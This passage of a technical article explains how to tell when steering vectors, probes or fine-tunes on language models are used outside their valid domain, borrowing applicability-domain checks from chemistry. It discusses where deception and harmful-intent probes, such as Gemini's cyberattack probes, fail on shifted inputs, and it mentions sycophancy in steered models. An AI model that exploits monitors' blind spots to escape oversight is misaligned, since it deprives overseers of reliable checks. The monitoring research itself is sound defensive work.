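# How to tell when a steering vector, probe or fine-tune is being used outside its valid domain

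## What is the valid domain of a steering vector, probe or fine-tune?

Steering vectors, probes and fine-tunes are built from a limited set of examples and used to control or monitor a language model. A steering vector is a direction added to the model's internal state to change its behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception or harmful intent, from that internal state. A fine-tune is a change to the model's weights made by further training. All three count as interventions, although a probe only reads the model's state. Developers usually test an intervention on inputs similar to the examples used to build it, then run it on whatever users send.

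The applicability domain of a steering vector, probe or fine-tune is the range of inputs on which it works with a stated reliability. The term comes from chemistry, where researchers use statistical models to predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity, and need to know which molecules a model is reliable for.

### Activations and the three interventions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so each activation is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Researchers often use the activation at the last token because each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last one can draw on the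 whole input. Many concepts that people can name, such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, correspond to directions in this space. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that steering methods rely on this observation.

To make a steering vector, a developer collects pairs of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest and in little else. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used questions with two answer options, one that showed the behaviour and one that did not. They ran the model on each question with each option, recorded the activation *a* at the option's token in one layer, and averaged the differences:

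*v* = average over questions of [*a*(question, positive option) − *a*(question, negative option)]

For a new input, the activation *h* at that layer becomes *h* + λ*v*, where the multiplier λ sets the steering strength and a negative λ reverses the direction. Most of Tan and colleagues' datasets held 1,000 examples, and they used 40% for fitting, so a typical vector was based on about 400 questions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted its vector on only 50 items, half of its dataset, and added it at every token position, whereas Tan and colleagues added theirs only at the last.

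A probe leaves the activation as it is. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes on statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Such a probe subtracts the average training activation μ from *h*, multiplies each of the resulting numbers by a learned weight, adds up the products, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

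*p*(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ))

Training adjusts the weights *w* until the probe assigns high probabilities to true statements and low probabilities to false ones. Probes need very little extra computation, because the model has already computed *h*. Google uses them in Gemini, its main language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports findings that informed this deployment.

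Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights and alters the computation on every later input. Steering usually needs less data and leaves the weights unchanged. An operator who distrusts a steering vector on one input can turn it off for that input by setting λ to zero, whereas turning off a fine-tune requires having kept the original weights.

### A truthfulness vector meets arithmetic

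Suppose a developer fits a truthfulness vector on a few hundred short trivia questions and finds that it helps. If users then start sending arithmetic problems, does the vector still point towards truth?

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *No Answer Needed*. They recorded a model's activation at the end of each question, before the model answered. They then subtracted the average activation for questions it went on to answer incorrectly from the average for those it answered correctly. The same kind of subtraction produces a steering vector, but they used the result as a probe, expecting a correct answer to be more likely the further an activation lay along that direction. They fitted the probe on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions.

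They reported the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the standard measure for such scores. Here it is the chance that the score ranks a random question the model will answer correctly above a random question it won't. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that the score separates the two groups well but ranks them in the wrong order. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less informative about any particular threshold an operator might use.

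For Llama 3.1 8B, the direction scored 0.804 on held-out trivia. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, it scored 0.534, barely above chance. But on bare sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" it scored 0.858, higher than on the trivia it was derived from. For the other five models, the direction also scored much higher on sums (at least 0.782) than on word problems (at most 0.601).

About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a robust direction, but performance on GSM8K's math word problems stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions the researchers used. However, directions they fitted on each dataset separately did decently on that same dataset. So the activations on word problems seem to carry some information about whether the model will succeed, but along a direction that trivia questions do not reveal.

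"Arithmetic" is therefore the wrong category for defining this probe's domain. A bare sum resembles a trivia question because both are short and the model can perhaps answer both from memory, while a word problem takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues found a similar boundary. Probes they fitted on one-operation equations carried over well to simple factual statements, but truth directions weakened when a statement took several steps to verify.

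### Why the model's own experience does not help

The model can easily identify arithmetic as a kind of text because its training data contained enormous amounts of it. But the vector summarises a few hundred activations, and nobody has observed its effects outside the contexts they came from.

Four hundred activations can vary in at most 399 independent directions, so in a 4,096-dimensional space there are at least 3,697 directions in which the fitting data did not vary at all. A prompt containing a sum or a legal contract can move the activation along those directions. The developer can still add *v* there, but would need to test whether the later layers respond as they did on trivia.

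A steering vector or probe that works on one kind of input may not work on another. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and found that the truth of simple facts became linearly readable in the early to middle layers, and that of arithmetic statements much later. A developer who picks the best layer for trivia may therefore be steering at a layer where the truth of a sum is not yet linearly readable. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" in front of the same simple factual statements, the truth directions in the early and middle layers were almost at right angles to the original ones.

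That question is ordinary English, so a check that measures how unlikely a text is under the model would miss the problem. A domain check is any score and threshold used to decide whether a new input lies inside the applicability domain. It has to compare the input with the data used to fit the intervention. This also applies to a fine-tune, which inherits the model's broad knowledge but has a tested effect only on inputs like those in its training and test sets.

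### Kinds of shift

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the fitting data. It is "near" OOD if the shift is small and "far" OOD if the shift is large. Research on image classifiers, including *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), often uses "near" and "far" only for pictures of classes that the classifier never saw. For the truthfulness vector, trivia from a different quiz would be near and a page of algebra would be far. The label depends on how distance is measured, since the bare sums are far from trivia in subject but near in form.

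Shifts also differ in what changes. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the correct answer or label, with *p* for the fitting data and *q* for deployment. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets out two cases that matter here:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, so *q*(*x*) ≠ *p*(*x*), while the relation between input and label stays put, *q*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y* | *x*). A developer trains on posts from one social media platform and tests on posts from another.
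- Concept shift: the inputs look the same, *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*), and the relation changes, *q*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *p*(*y* | *x*). The same news story is local news for one paper and world news for another.

Moving from trivia to arithmetic is covariate shift, at least at the level of text, because the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question, such as 37 + 15, stays the same. In concept shift, the right answer to the same question changes. For example, a trivia question about who holds some office can have a new answer after an election, even though the words and the activation can be identical.

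The distinction is less clear inside the model. A linear probe reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to one score. High scores went with correct answers on trivia but hardly did on word problems. Judged by the score alone, this is concept shift, because the meaning of a given score has changed, but the whole activation might show that the inputs have moved to a new region. This is the main reason to run a domain check on activations rather than rely on the probe's confidence.

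### Familiarity, effect and harm

Three questions about an input tend to run together in discussions of valid domains:

- Familiarity: is the input like the fitting data?
- Effect: does the intervention still do there what its developer intended?
- Harm: does it damage something else there?

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes whether an image is familiar to a classifier from whether the classifier gets it right. One example brightens photographs step by step, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 93.7% to 80.4% after one step and to 37.9% after three. It is unclear whether the slightly brightened photographs are out-of-distribution, but the classifier still gets most of them right, so a monitor that rejects them discards good predictions. Accepting everything familiar is worse in a safety-critical system, because it lets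 through the classifier's errors on ordinary pictures. The paper therefore proposes judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which covers aircraft landing, uses three monitors: one for familiarity, one for likely errors, and one for the operating conditions that the engineers specified in advance.

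Interventions on language models can work on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. The direction worked on the bare sums, although they were an unfamiliar subject. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes a similar case in steering, where a vector for the model's belief in its own answer came from a quite different dataset and was tested on 188 GSM8K problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong. Weakening the belief led the model to correct 37.77% of them. Strengthening it led to corrections on 17.55%, so some of the benefit probably came from disturbing a failed solution in any way at all. Tan and colleagues found that, for several behaviours, the steering vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way, even though the test questions came from the same dataset as the fitting questions.

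An intervention can succeed at its task and still do damage, so harm has to be tested separately. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a vector meant to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from agreeing with users just to please them. The vector passed the usual evaluation, but it also made the model agree less with factually correct statements, although the effect on those was much weaker. The damage can also appear in a behaviour other than the one being targeted. In the benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025), steering a model to refuse less often also made it more sycophantic.

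A domain check directly tests only whether an input is familiar, so its practical value depends on how well familiarity predicts effect and harm, which varies. Materials science offers decent evidence for the link. In *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that predictions generally got worse as inputs became less like the training data. They also pointed out that a model's domain has no unique definition, and tried four: chemical similarity, small errors on single cases, small errors on groups of cases, and trustworthy estimates of uncertainty. Someone therefore has to choose the "stated reliability" in the definition. For example, a truthfulness vector has a wider domain if it only has to help on average over a set of questions than if it must hardly ever make an answer worse.

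### Working without labels

A developer who had the correct answers wouldn't need a proxy, because they could measure the vector's effect on each kind of input and switch it off where it failed. Those answers usually aren't available in deployment. A user who asks an arithmetic question presumably doesn't know the answer and sees only the steered reply, so nobody learns what the model would have written without the vector. Running the model both with and without the vector would show whether the replies differ, but not which one is right. Even the encouraging GSM8K result relied on labels, since the experimenters selected problems the model had got wrong and had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong token to show where to steer.

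For some properties, labels are scarce in the laboratory too. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and that without them it is hard to say how well a deception probe works anywhere. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that concept shift generally can't be detected without labels, because the right answers can change while the inputs look the same.

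For every input, the operator has the new activation and the stored activations of the fitting data, so a domain check has to work from those. The check's developer can use labelled questions of the kinds that users might send to test beforehand whether the intervention fails more often as the check's score rises. For the truthfulness vector, that means testing bare sums and word problems as well as more trivia. If the check flags both kinds of arithmetic, including questions on which the vector works, it will have an excellent AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs but a lower one for detecting failures, which is the one the operator needs.

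## How do chemists decide whether a model applies to a new molecule?

Toxicologists often need a prediction for a chemical that nobody has tested, so they too have to judge a model's reliability without knowing the correct answer. They usually use a quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR), a statistical model that predicts a chemical's effect from numbers, called descriptors, that describe its structure. Some descriptors are simple, such as molecular weight, and others are abstract indices of shape or charge. In a domain check for a steering vector or probe, the activation takes the place of the descriptors.

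*Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption* (Hou, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict how strongly chemicals bind to transthyretin, a protein that carries thyroid hormone in the blood. The researchers calculated 5,636 descriptors for each of 1,499 chemicals, kept 25 that were highly informative about binding, and fitted the models on 1,001 of the chemicals. The models return a number for any molecule whose 25 descriptors can be calculated, even if it barely resembles the chemicals they were fitted on.

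### The OECD's third principle

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that publishes standard methods for testing chemicals, has five principles for QSAR models intended for regulatory use. A model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of its fit, robustness and predictive power, and, if possible, a mechanistic interpretation (Vallés-Pardo, Serrano-Candelas and colleagues, 2024, *GenoITS*). A common definition of the domain, given in *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding*, includes the advice that chemists should ideally use a model only within its domain, "by interpolation not extrapolation".

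The third principle matters because companies can use computer predictions instead of experiments to meet some safety requirements under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law. If a regulator accepts a wrong prediction, there may be no measurement to correct it. Vallés-Pardo and colleagues built GenoITS, which combines five QSAR models to predict whether a substance damages genetic material. When a prediction falls outside a model's domain and could change the overall verdict, the software flags the substance as needing a laboratory test.

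### Drawing a boundary around the training data

The OECD principle does not specify how to draw the boundary. *Scikit-fingerprints* (Adamczyk and Staniszewski, 2026), a software library for chemists, provides 11 methods for doing so, which can give different results for the same molecule.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model uses two descriptors, size and oiliness, which the developer has rescaled to a mean of 0 and a spread of about 1. The training set has 80 molecules: 40 small, water-soluble ones around the point (−1, −1) and 40 large, oily ones around (1, 1). Each group has ten molecules at each of four points, 0.2 above, below, left and right of its centre. Of two new molecules, one is large but water-soluble, at (1, −1), and the other is average in both size and oiliness, at (0, 0). Neither is similar to any molecule in the training set.

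**Descriptor ranges.** The simplest check records the lowest and highest training value of each descriptor and accepts a molecule if all its values fall between them. These ranges form a box around the training data. When a molecule fails, the chemist can see which descriptor is out of range. But the check treats descriptors one at a time, so it accepts any combination of ordinary values, including the large, water-soluble molecule. Chemists use principal component analysis (PCA) to tilt the box along the main directions in which the data vary, which removes the empty corners. The tilted box rejects the large, water-soluble molecule but still accepts the middling one.

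The **convex hull** is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. In two dimensions, it's the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. Here the hull runs diagonally from one group to the other, so the large, water-soluble molecule is outside and the middling one is inside. In a more extreme example from Schultz and colleagues, the training points lie on a circle and the hull includes the whole empty middle.

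**Distance to the centroid** is the straight-line distance from a new molecule to the average of the training points. It identifies molecules that are extreme overall but works poorly when the data form separate groups or a narrow band. In the example, the centroid is at (0, 0), where there are no training molecules, so the middling molecule gets the best possible score.

**Nearest neighbours.** A chemist can instead measure the distance to the closest training molecule, the distance to the *k*-th closest, or the average distance to the *k* closest. This catches both new molecules because it makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. Its main weakness is that, with a small *k*, a molecule near one isolated training example can score as well as a molecule surrounded by dozens. The result also depends on the choice of distance and of *k*, and Schultz and colleagues note that there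 is no unique way to choose them.

Chemists often run the neighbour check on fingerprints, which are long lists of ones and zeros that record whether a molecule contains particular structural features. They usually measure Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50, and they share 30, their similarity is 30/60 = 0.5. GenoITS accepts a molecule on this criterion if its similarity to any training molecule exceeds 0.528, so this pair falls slightly short. Adamczyk and Staniszewski point out that similarity depends on the choice of fingerprint, and their library has more than 30. Predictions for a molecule very similar to a training molecule can still be wrong, because a tiny structural change sometimes alters a molecule's activity greatly.

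**Kernel density.** Schultz and colleagues place a small hill on every training point, add up the hills, and read off the height at the new molecule. This estimates how densely the training data cover that spot. They turn the height into a dissimilarity score between 0 and 1:

*d* = 1 − density(*x*) / (highest density at any training point)

A score of 0 means that the molecule is where the training data are densest. The hill around each training point has a limited width, so a molecule beyond all the hills scores exactly 1. Density can follow separate groups, rings and gaps in the training data, and it gives one stray training point less weight than a cluster. But the score doesn't distinguish a molecule just beyond the last hill from one very far away, and it depends on the width of the hills. Schultz and colleagues also warn that density may carry too little information when there are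 very many features, a serious concern for activations with thousands of numbers.

The table shows the result of each check for the two molecules, including leverage, which the next part explains. The limits come from the invented training set, and the density row uses hills that extend 0.5 from their centres.

| Check | Limit for "inside" | Large, water-soluble (1, −1) | Middling (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
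| Descriptor ranges | −1.2 to 1.2 for each | Inside | Inside |
| Distance to centroid | 1.56 | 1.41, inside | 0, inside |
| Convex hull | Diagonal band | Outside | Inside |
| Leverage | 0.11 | 1.26, outside | 0.01, inside |
| Nearest training molecule | 0.4 | 1.8, outside | 1.28, outside |
| Kernel density score | Below 1 | 1, outside | 1, outside |

Whether the mid-sized molecule is really outside the domain depends on how activity relates to the descriptors. If activity rises in a straight line from the small molecules to the large ones, a linear model will predict the middle well, and rejecting the molecule discards a good prediction. If activity peaks halfway, the model will be wrong there, and nothing in the training data would have shown it. Density and nearest-neighbour checks are the cautious choice because they assume nothing about the shape of the relation across a gap in the data.

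### Leverage and the Williams plot

Leverage comes from linear regression. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of the training data, while allowing for how much the data vary in each direction and which descriptors rise and fall together. For a molecule with descriptors *x* and a training set whose descriptors form the rows of a matrix *X*, the leverage is

*h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*

In the example, size and oiliness nearly always rise together, so a large, oily molecule is unremarkable. A large, water-soluble one breaks the pattern and has high leverage, even though many training molecules are at least as far from the centroid in a straight line.

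The usual warning value is

*h*\* = 3(*p* + 1)/*n*

where *p* is the number of descriptors and *n* the number of training molecules. The extra 1 stands for the regression's constant term. If *X* includes a column of ones for that term, the training molecules' leverages average exactly (*p* + 1)/*n*, so *h*\* is three times the average. The factor of three is a convention and comes with no promise about the size of the errors beyond it. GenoITS uses 3*p*/*n* instead, which makes little difference unless there are very few descriptors.

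Hou and colleagues used 25 descriptors and 1,001 training chemicals, which gave a threshold of *h*\* = 3 × 26/1,001, or about 0.08. Of their 199 test chemicals, 97.5% were inside the domain, as were 96.0% of another 299 validation chemicals. The researchers caution that these percentages are high mainly because all the chemicals came from the same inventory. The percentages do not prove that the model works on new kinds of chemicals. Similarly, a developer who finds that 97% of held-out trivia questions fall inside a truthfulness vector's domain has learned almost nothing about whether the vector works on arithmetic.

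The predictions inside the domain were not especially accurate either. The best single model explained 89% of the variation in binding among its training chemicals but only 58% in the test set and 55% in the validation set, even though nearly all the chemicals in those two sets passed the leverage check. Errors were much larger for strong binders. On a scale where 100 means the chemical fully displaces a marker from the protein, the average error was 14.55 points for test chemicals below about 30 and 26.19 points for those above about 70. Hou and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few strong binders and that these were more varied in structure.

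Chemists often display leverage on a Williams plot, which has each molecule's leverage on the horizontal axis and its standardised residual (the prediction error divided by the typical error) on the vertical axis. A vertical line marks *h*\*, and horizontal lines mark the largest errors the chemist will accept, often two or three times the typical error. The plot separates two problems that a single accuracy figure would combine. Molecules far to the right have unusual structures, although the model may still predict them well. Molecules on the left that lie far above or below zero have ordinary structures but unexpected activity, perhaps because of a faulty measurement or a mechanism that the descriptors don't capture.

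The vertical axis requires the measured activity, so chemists can place only tested molecules on the plot. For an untested molecule, they have only the leverage. *Predicted Adsorption Affinity for Enteric Microbial Metabolites to Metal and Carbon Nanomaterials* uses a variant, the Insubria graph, which plots the model's prediction instead of the error. A molecule then counts as within the model's domain only if it has an ordinary structure and its prediction falls within set limits. This works without labels, and an operator could apply the same idea to a probe by flagging scores far beyond any it gave on its fitting data.

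### Does distance track error?

A boundary is useful only if predictions are worse beyond it. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) tested whether this was true for 11 kinds of toxicity. They removed near-duplicate molecules, clustered the rest by structure, and assigned whole clusters to training, validation or testing, so that close relatives were less likely to be split between sets. They then sorted the test molecules into quarters by their highest Tanimoto similarity to any training molecule.

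The average AUROC was 0.77 in the quarter furthest from the training data and 0.86 in the nearest quarter. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which scores yes-or-no predictions and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.28 in the furthest quarter and 0.44 in the nearest. Predictions were less accurate further from the training data, but even in the furthest quarter they were well above chance, and a strict domain check would have discarded many useful ones.

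The effect of similarity also varied widely between kinds of toxicity, which the averages don't show. For one test of binding to the oestrogen receptor, AUROC rose from 0.71 in the furthest quarter to 0.96 in the nearest. For the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria, AUROC changed only modestly, and for several other tests it did not rise steadily. Strømme and colleagues therefore treat similarity as a guide to performance across the whole set of tests, not as a rule for single molecules. The same may well hold for steering, where a distance from the fitting data that is harmless for one behaviour could ruin the results for another.

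The density study by Schultz and colleagues covers more types of model. They tested four types of model on each of five datasets, four of material properties and one artificial, and made test sets increasingly unlike the training data. In one experiment, they counted a prediction as in-domain if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the property's mean. They looked for the density threshold that best separated good predictions from bad ones.

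They judged each threshold by its precision (the share of accepted predictions that were good), its recall (the share of good predictions that it accepted), and F1, an average of the two that is high only when both are. F1 was at least 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because accepting everything gives an F1 of 0.77 when 62% of predictions are good. In seven of the 20 combinations, including three of the four models of superconductors, the threshold with the best F1 accepted practically everything. On a more informative measure that covers all possible thresholds, density beat the baseline in all 20 combinations, by margins ranging from 0.08 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

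Density scores worked much better for groups of predictions than for single ones. When Schultz and colleagues pooled predictions with similar density scores and judged each pool by its overall error, they could separate good pools from bad ones perfectly in 16 of 20 combinations. They caution that this partly reflects how they formed the pools, and that choosing the best threshold afterwards may have overfitted. Still, some improvement is to be expected, because pooling averages out predictions that are right by accident far from the training data or wrong by accident close to it.

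Density was also poor at identifying very accurate predictions. For one model on the artificial dataset, Schultz and colleagues cut the maximum error for a good prediction to one hundredth of the original limit. Very few predictions then qualified, and precision fell from 0.93 to 0.19. An operator can probably use a domain check to judge whether a model will do better than a naive guess, but not whether it will be almost exactly right.

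Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) applied the density method to about 11 million surfaces in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*. They predicted each surface's work function, which is the energy needed to pull an electron out of it. They chose a cut-off of *d* = 0.97 because the typical error there was about half the natural spread of the work function, a stricter standard than Schultz and colleagues used. About 95% of the surfaces passed.

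They also tested their model on three kinds of held-out data. The average error was 0.10 electronvolts when they held out random surfaces and 0.12 when they held out whole materials. It jumped to 1.87 when they trained only on work functions between 2 and 10 electronvolts and tested on surfaces outside that range. Their model was a random forest, which averages training values and so can't predict anything beyond them. Holding out whole materials barely raised the error, although it looked like a demanding test. The large increase came from a shift in the work function itself, which an operator doesn't know before making a prediction.

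### Novelty or confidence?

All the checks so far measure novelty by comparing the new input with the training inputs, without using the model's output. Confidence measures also use the model. A common method is to fit many copies of the model on random resamples of the training data and measure how much their predictions for the new input differ. If the copies disagree widely, the training data do not determine the answer.

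Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024) compared the two approaches in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*. They were motivated by vaccine manufacturing, where a model predicts a batch's yield from sensor readings, but they used five public datasets on house prices, the energy efficiency of buildings, abalone shells and red wine. They applied eight methods to seven regression models. For each method, they ranked the test cases from safest to riskiest and accepted them in that order while the running average error stayed within a fixed limit. A better method accepts more cases within that limit.

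Disagreement between copies of the model did best, covering 62% of test cases on average. Leverage covered 48%, distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour covered 46%, and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two points from the origin, covered 23%. The ranking varied a lot between datasets. Leverage covered 68% of the Californian house prices, compared with 48% for disagreement, but only 27% of the energy data. For Boston house prices, nearest-neighbour distance covered 72% and disagreement 68%.

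Confidence estimates seem to work best when they come from the model that makes the prediction. Khurshid and colleagues also tried a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are ranges of plausible values instead of single numbers, so repeated runs give a spread of answers. That spread covered 45% of cases when applied to other models' predictions and 68% when applied to the network's own. Differences in accuracy may explain part of that gap, because coverage also rises when the underlying model is more accurate.

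These results are limited evidence against checking activations instead of trusting a probe's own confidence. Khurshid and colleagues drew their training and test cases from the same datasets, in a 70:30 split, so they mostly measured how well each method finds the harder cases within a familiar population. A domain check has to work on inputs from a different population, where confidence can become less reliable. In Strømme and colleagues' experiment, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies averaged 0.08 for the quarter of molecules nearest to the training data and 0.13 for the furthest quarter. Confidence could be even more misleading in the random forest of Meng and colleagues. None of its trees can predict a value outside the training range, so they could all give similar answers that are badly wrong.

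It therefore makes sense to use both novelty and confidence where both are available. A probe comes with a confidence score, and it takes little compute to fit 20 more probes on resampled data and see whether they agree. A steering vector makes no prediction, so it has no confidence score. The nearest equivalent would be to fit several vectors on different samples of the questions and compare the resulting replies. This would mean generating every reply several times, so novelty is the only practical measure for routine use.

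### What chemists do in practice

Chemists have not agreed on a method. Evangelista and Papa (2025), in *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, examined 86 models of how chemicals disrupt the thyroid hormone system, from 30 papers published between 2010 and 2024. About 44% of the models used leverage, the most common method. Others used straight-line distance, Tanimoto similarity, predicted probabilities or a mixture of these.

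Developers did not explicitly define a domain for 32 of the 86 models (about 37%), which Evangelista and Papa call alarming. Yet developers had tested 83 of the 86 on data not used for fitting, so they evidently considered a held-out test necessary but not a stated domain. In a few cases the omission did little harm. For instance, developers fitted two of the models to 22 polychlorinated biphenyls, members of a small family of industrial chemicals, and applied them only to the rest of that family.

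When chemists use several checks together, the rule for combining them can matter more than the checks themselves. GenoITS runs four (ranges, straight-line distance, leverage and Tanimoto similarity) and accepts a molecule that passes any one of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods to Evaluate Cardiotoxicity* describes a similar policy, in which a chemical is considered for removal only if all five methods place it outside the domain. Under such rules, the loosest check determines the result, so both molecules in the invented example would be accepted on the range test alone, whatever their leverage or density. Requiring a molecule to pass every check has the opposite problem, because each additional check rejects more good predictions. GenoITS reports which checks a molecule passed, so users can apply a stricter rule.

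Elsayad and Elsayad (2026), in *Explainable Multi-Isoform QSAR, PubChem Concordance, and Applicability-Domain-Guided Prioritization*, looked for drugs that block particular forms of carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme involved in regulating acidity. They combined fingerprint similarity, the distance to the five nearest neighbours and leverage to sort molecules into grades, from very high support to out of domain, instead of drawing a single yes-or-no boundary. They measured the error in each grade using held-out molecules with known activity. The error rose from the best-supported grade to the worst, so a user could attach an expected error to each one. For one form of the enzyme, most of the promising candidates fell into the low grades, and the researchers labelled them exploratory instead of discarding them.

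Chemists can also choose between methods by calibrating them against known errors. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* compares several methods by how much accuracy improves when the chemist removes the molecules outside the domain, and by how many molecules remain. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, found that the thresholds, as well as the methods, strongly influence what counts as extrapolation. In one of the datasets that Schultz and colleagues used, a threshold strict enough to ensure that 95% of the accepted materials came from a suitable chemical group also rejected 80% of the suitable ones.

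## How are leverage, distance and density computed on activations?

The chemists' formulas stay the same when activations replace descriptors, but the ratio of examples to variables changes. Hou and colleagues had 1,001 chemicals with 25 descriptors each, whereas a developer might have 400 trivia questions with 4,096 activation values each.

### From leverage to Mahalanobis distance

Let *x* be the activation of a new input, and let *X* have one row for each of the *n* fitting examples. Each row holds a 1 followed by that example's activation, and *x* starts with a 1 too. As for molecules, the leverage is

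*h* = *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*x*

Subtracting the average activation μ from every row makes this easier to interpret, and leaves *h* unchanged because the column of ones already allows for such a shift. *X*ᵀ*X* then splits into two separate blocks. One is the number *n*, and the other is (*n* − 1)*S*, where *S* is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. Inverting the blocks one at a time gives

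*h* = 1/*n* + *D*²/(*n* − 1), where *D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*x* − μ)

From here on, *x* is the activation without the extra 1. *D* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the input is from the average in units of the data's spread. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression textbook, proves the identity relating leverage to *D* for the examples used for fitting, and the same algebra holds for new inputs. Leverage and Mahalanobis distance therefore rank inputs in the same order, so a developer needs only one.

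*D*² is simplest along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how much the data vary along them. If *z*ᵢ is the input's position along component *i*, measured from the average, and *s*ᵢ is the spread of the fitting data along it, then

*D*² = sum over components of *z*ᵢ²/*s*ᵢ²

An input that is three standard deviations from the mean along one component, one standard deviation along another, and at the mean on the rest has *D*² = 9 + 1 = 10. A step of a given length away from the mean adds more to *D*² in directions where the fitting data vary less.

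In linear regression, the prediction at *x* has variance σ²*h*, where *h* is the leverage of *x* and σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The error on a new outcome has variance σ²(1 + *h*), because the new outcome has noise of its own. A similar formula holds for a logistic probe, with more weight on examples whose predicted probability is near 0.5. For a steering vector, which makes no prediction, *h* only measures how unfamiliar the input is.

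Work that explicitly applies QSAR's domain checks to steering vectors or probes is hard to find and may not exist, but research on out-of-distribution detection has applied the same formulas to neural networks. In *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021) considered adding a new input to a classifier's training data under each possible label, and asked how much the classifier's answer would change. For a network's last layer, the result depends on *h*/(1 + *h*), which is the leverage the input would have after joining the training set. Their score also depends on the classifier's confidence, and falls to zero when the classifier is certain, however far the input is from the training data. This seems risky for a truthfulness probe, which can be confidently wrong on word problems, so an operator would do better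 to look at leverage and confidence separately.

### More dimensions than examples

With 4,096 numbers per activation, *X*ᵀ*X* is a 4,097 × 4,097 matrix, and it has an inverse only if *X* has at least 4,097 linearly independent rows. With only 400 examples, the inverse doesn't exist, so the formula for *h* can't be used.

Software will often return a leverage value even when the data's covariance matrix can't be inverted, using a pseudo-inverse that ignores every direction in which the data don't vary. *PCA leverage* (2015) covers an extreme case, brain scans with 100,000 to 200,000 measurements at each of a few hundred moments. Unless the number of dimensions is reduced first, every scan has a leverage of exactly 1, so leverage can't distinguish one scan from another. For new inputs, the formula of Bibas and colleagues, *h*/(1 + *h*), reaches its maximum of 1 whenever any part of an input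 lies outside the directions that the training data span. Nearly every new activation has such a part, including those from ordinary trivia questions.

Slightly more examples than dimensions would not be enough either. By chance, the sample will vary too little in some directions, and dividing by those tiny variances inflates *D*². Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) found in *MaRS*, a study of medical images, that a Mahalanobis check generally got notably worse when they moved from networks with 384 features to ones with 768. They think unreliable covariance estimates are the likely reason.

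More data would help, and estimating a covariance takes no labels. *How is BERT surprised?* (Li et al., 2021) fitted a mean and covariance to the 768-dimensional token activations of BERT and two similar language models, then used the resulting score to pick the ungrammatical sentence from each of many pairs. Accuracy levelled off once the fit used about 1,000 ordinary sentences, which gave about 15,000 token activations, or 20 per dimension. At the same ratio, a model with 4,096 dimensions would need about 80,000. A developer with only 400 labelled trivia questions could get closer to that number by running the model on a large unlabelled trivia collection.

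### Ridge terms, shrinkage and principal components

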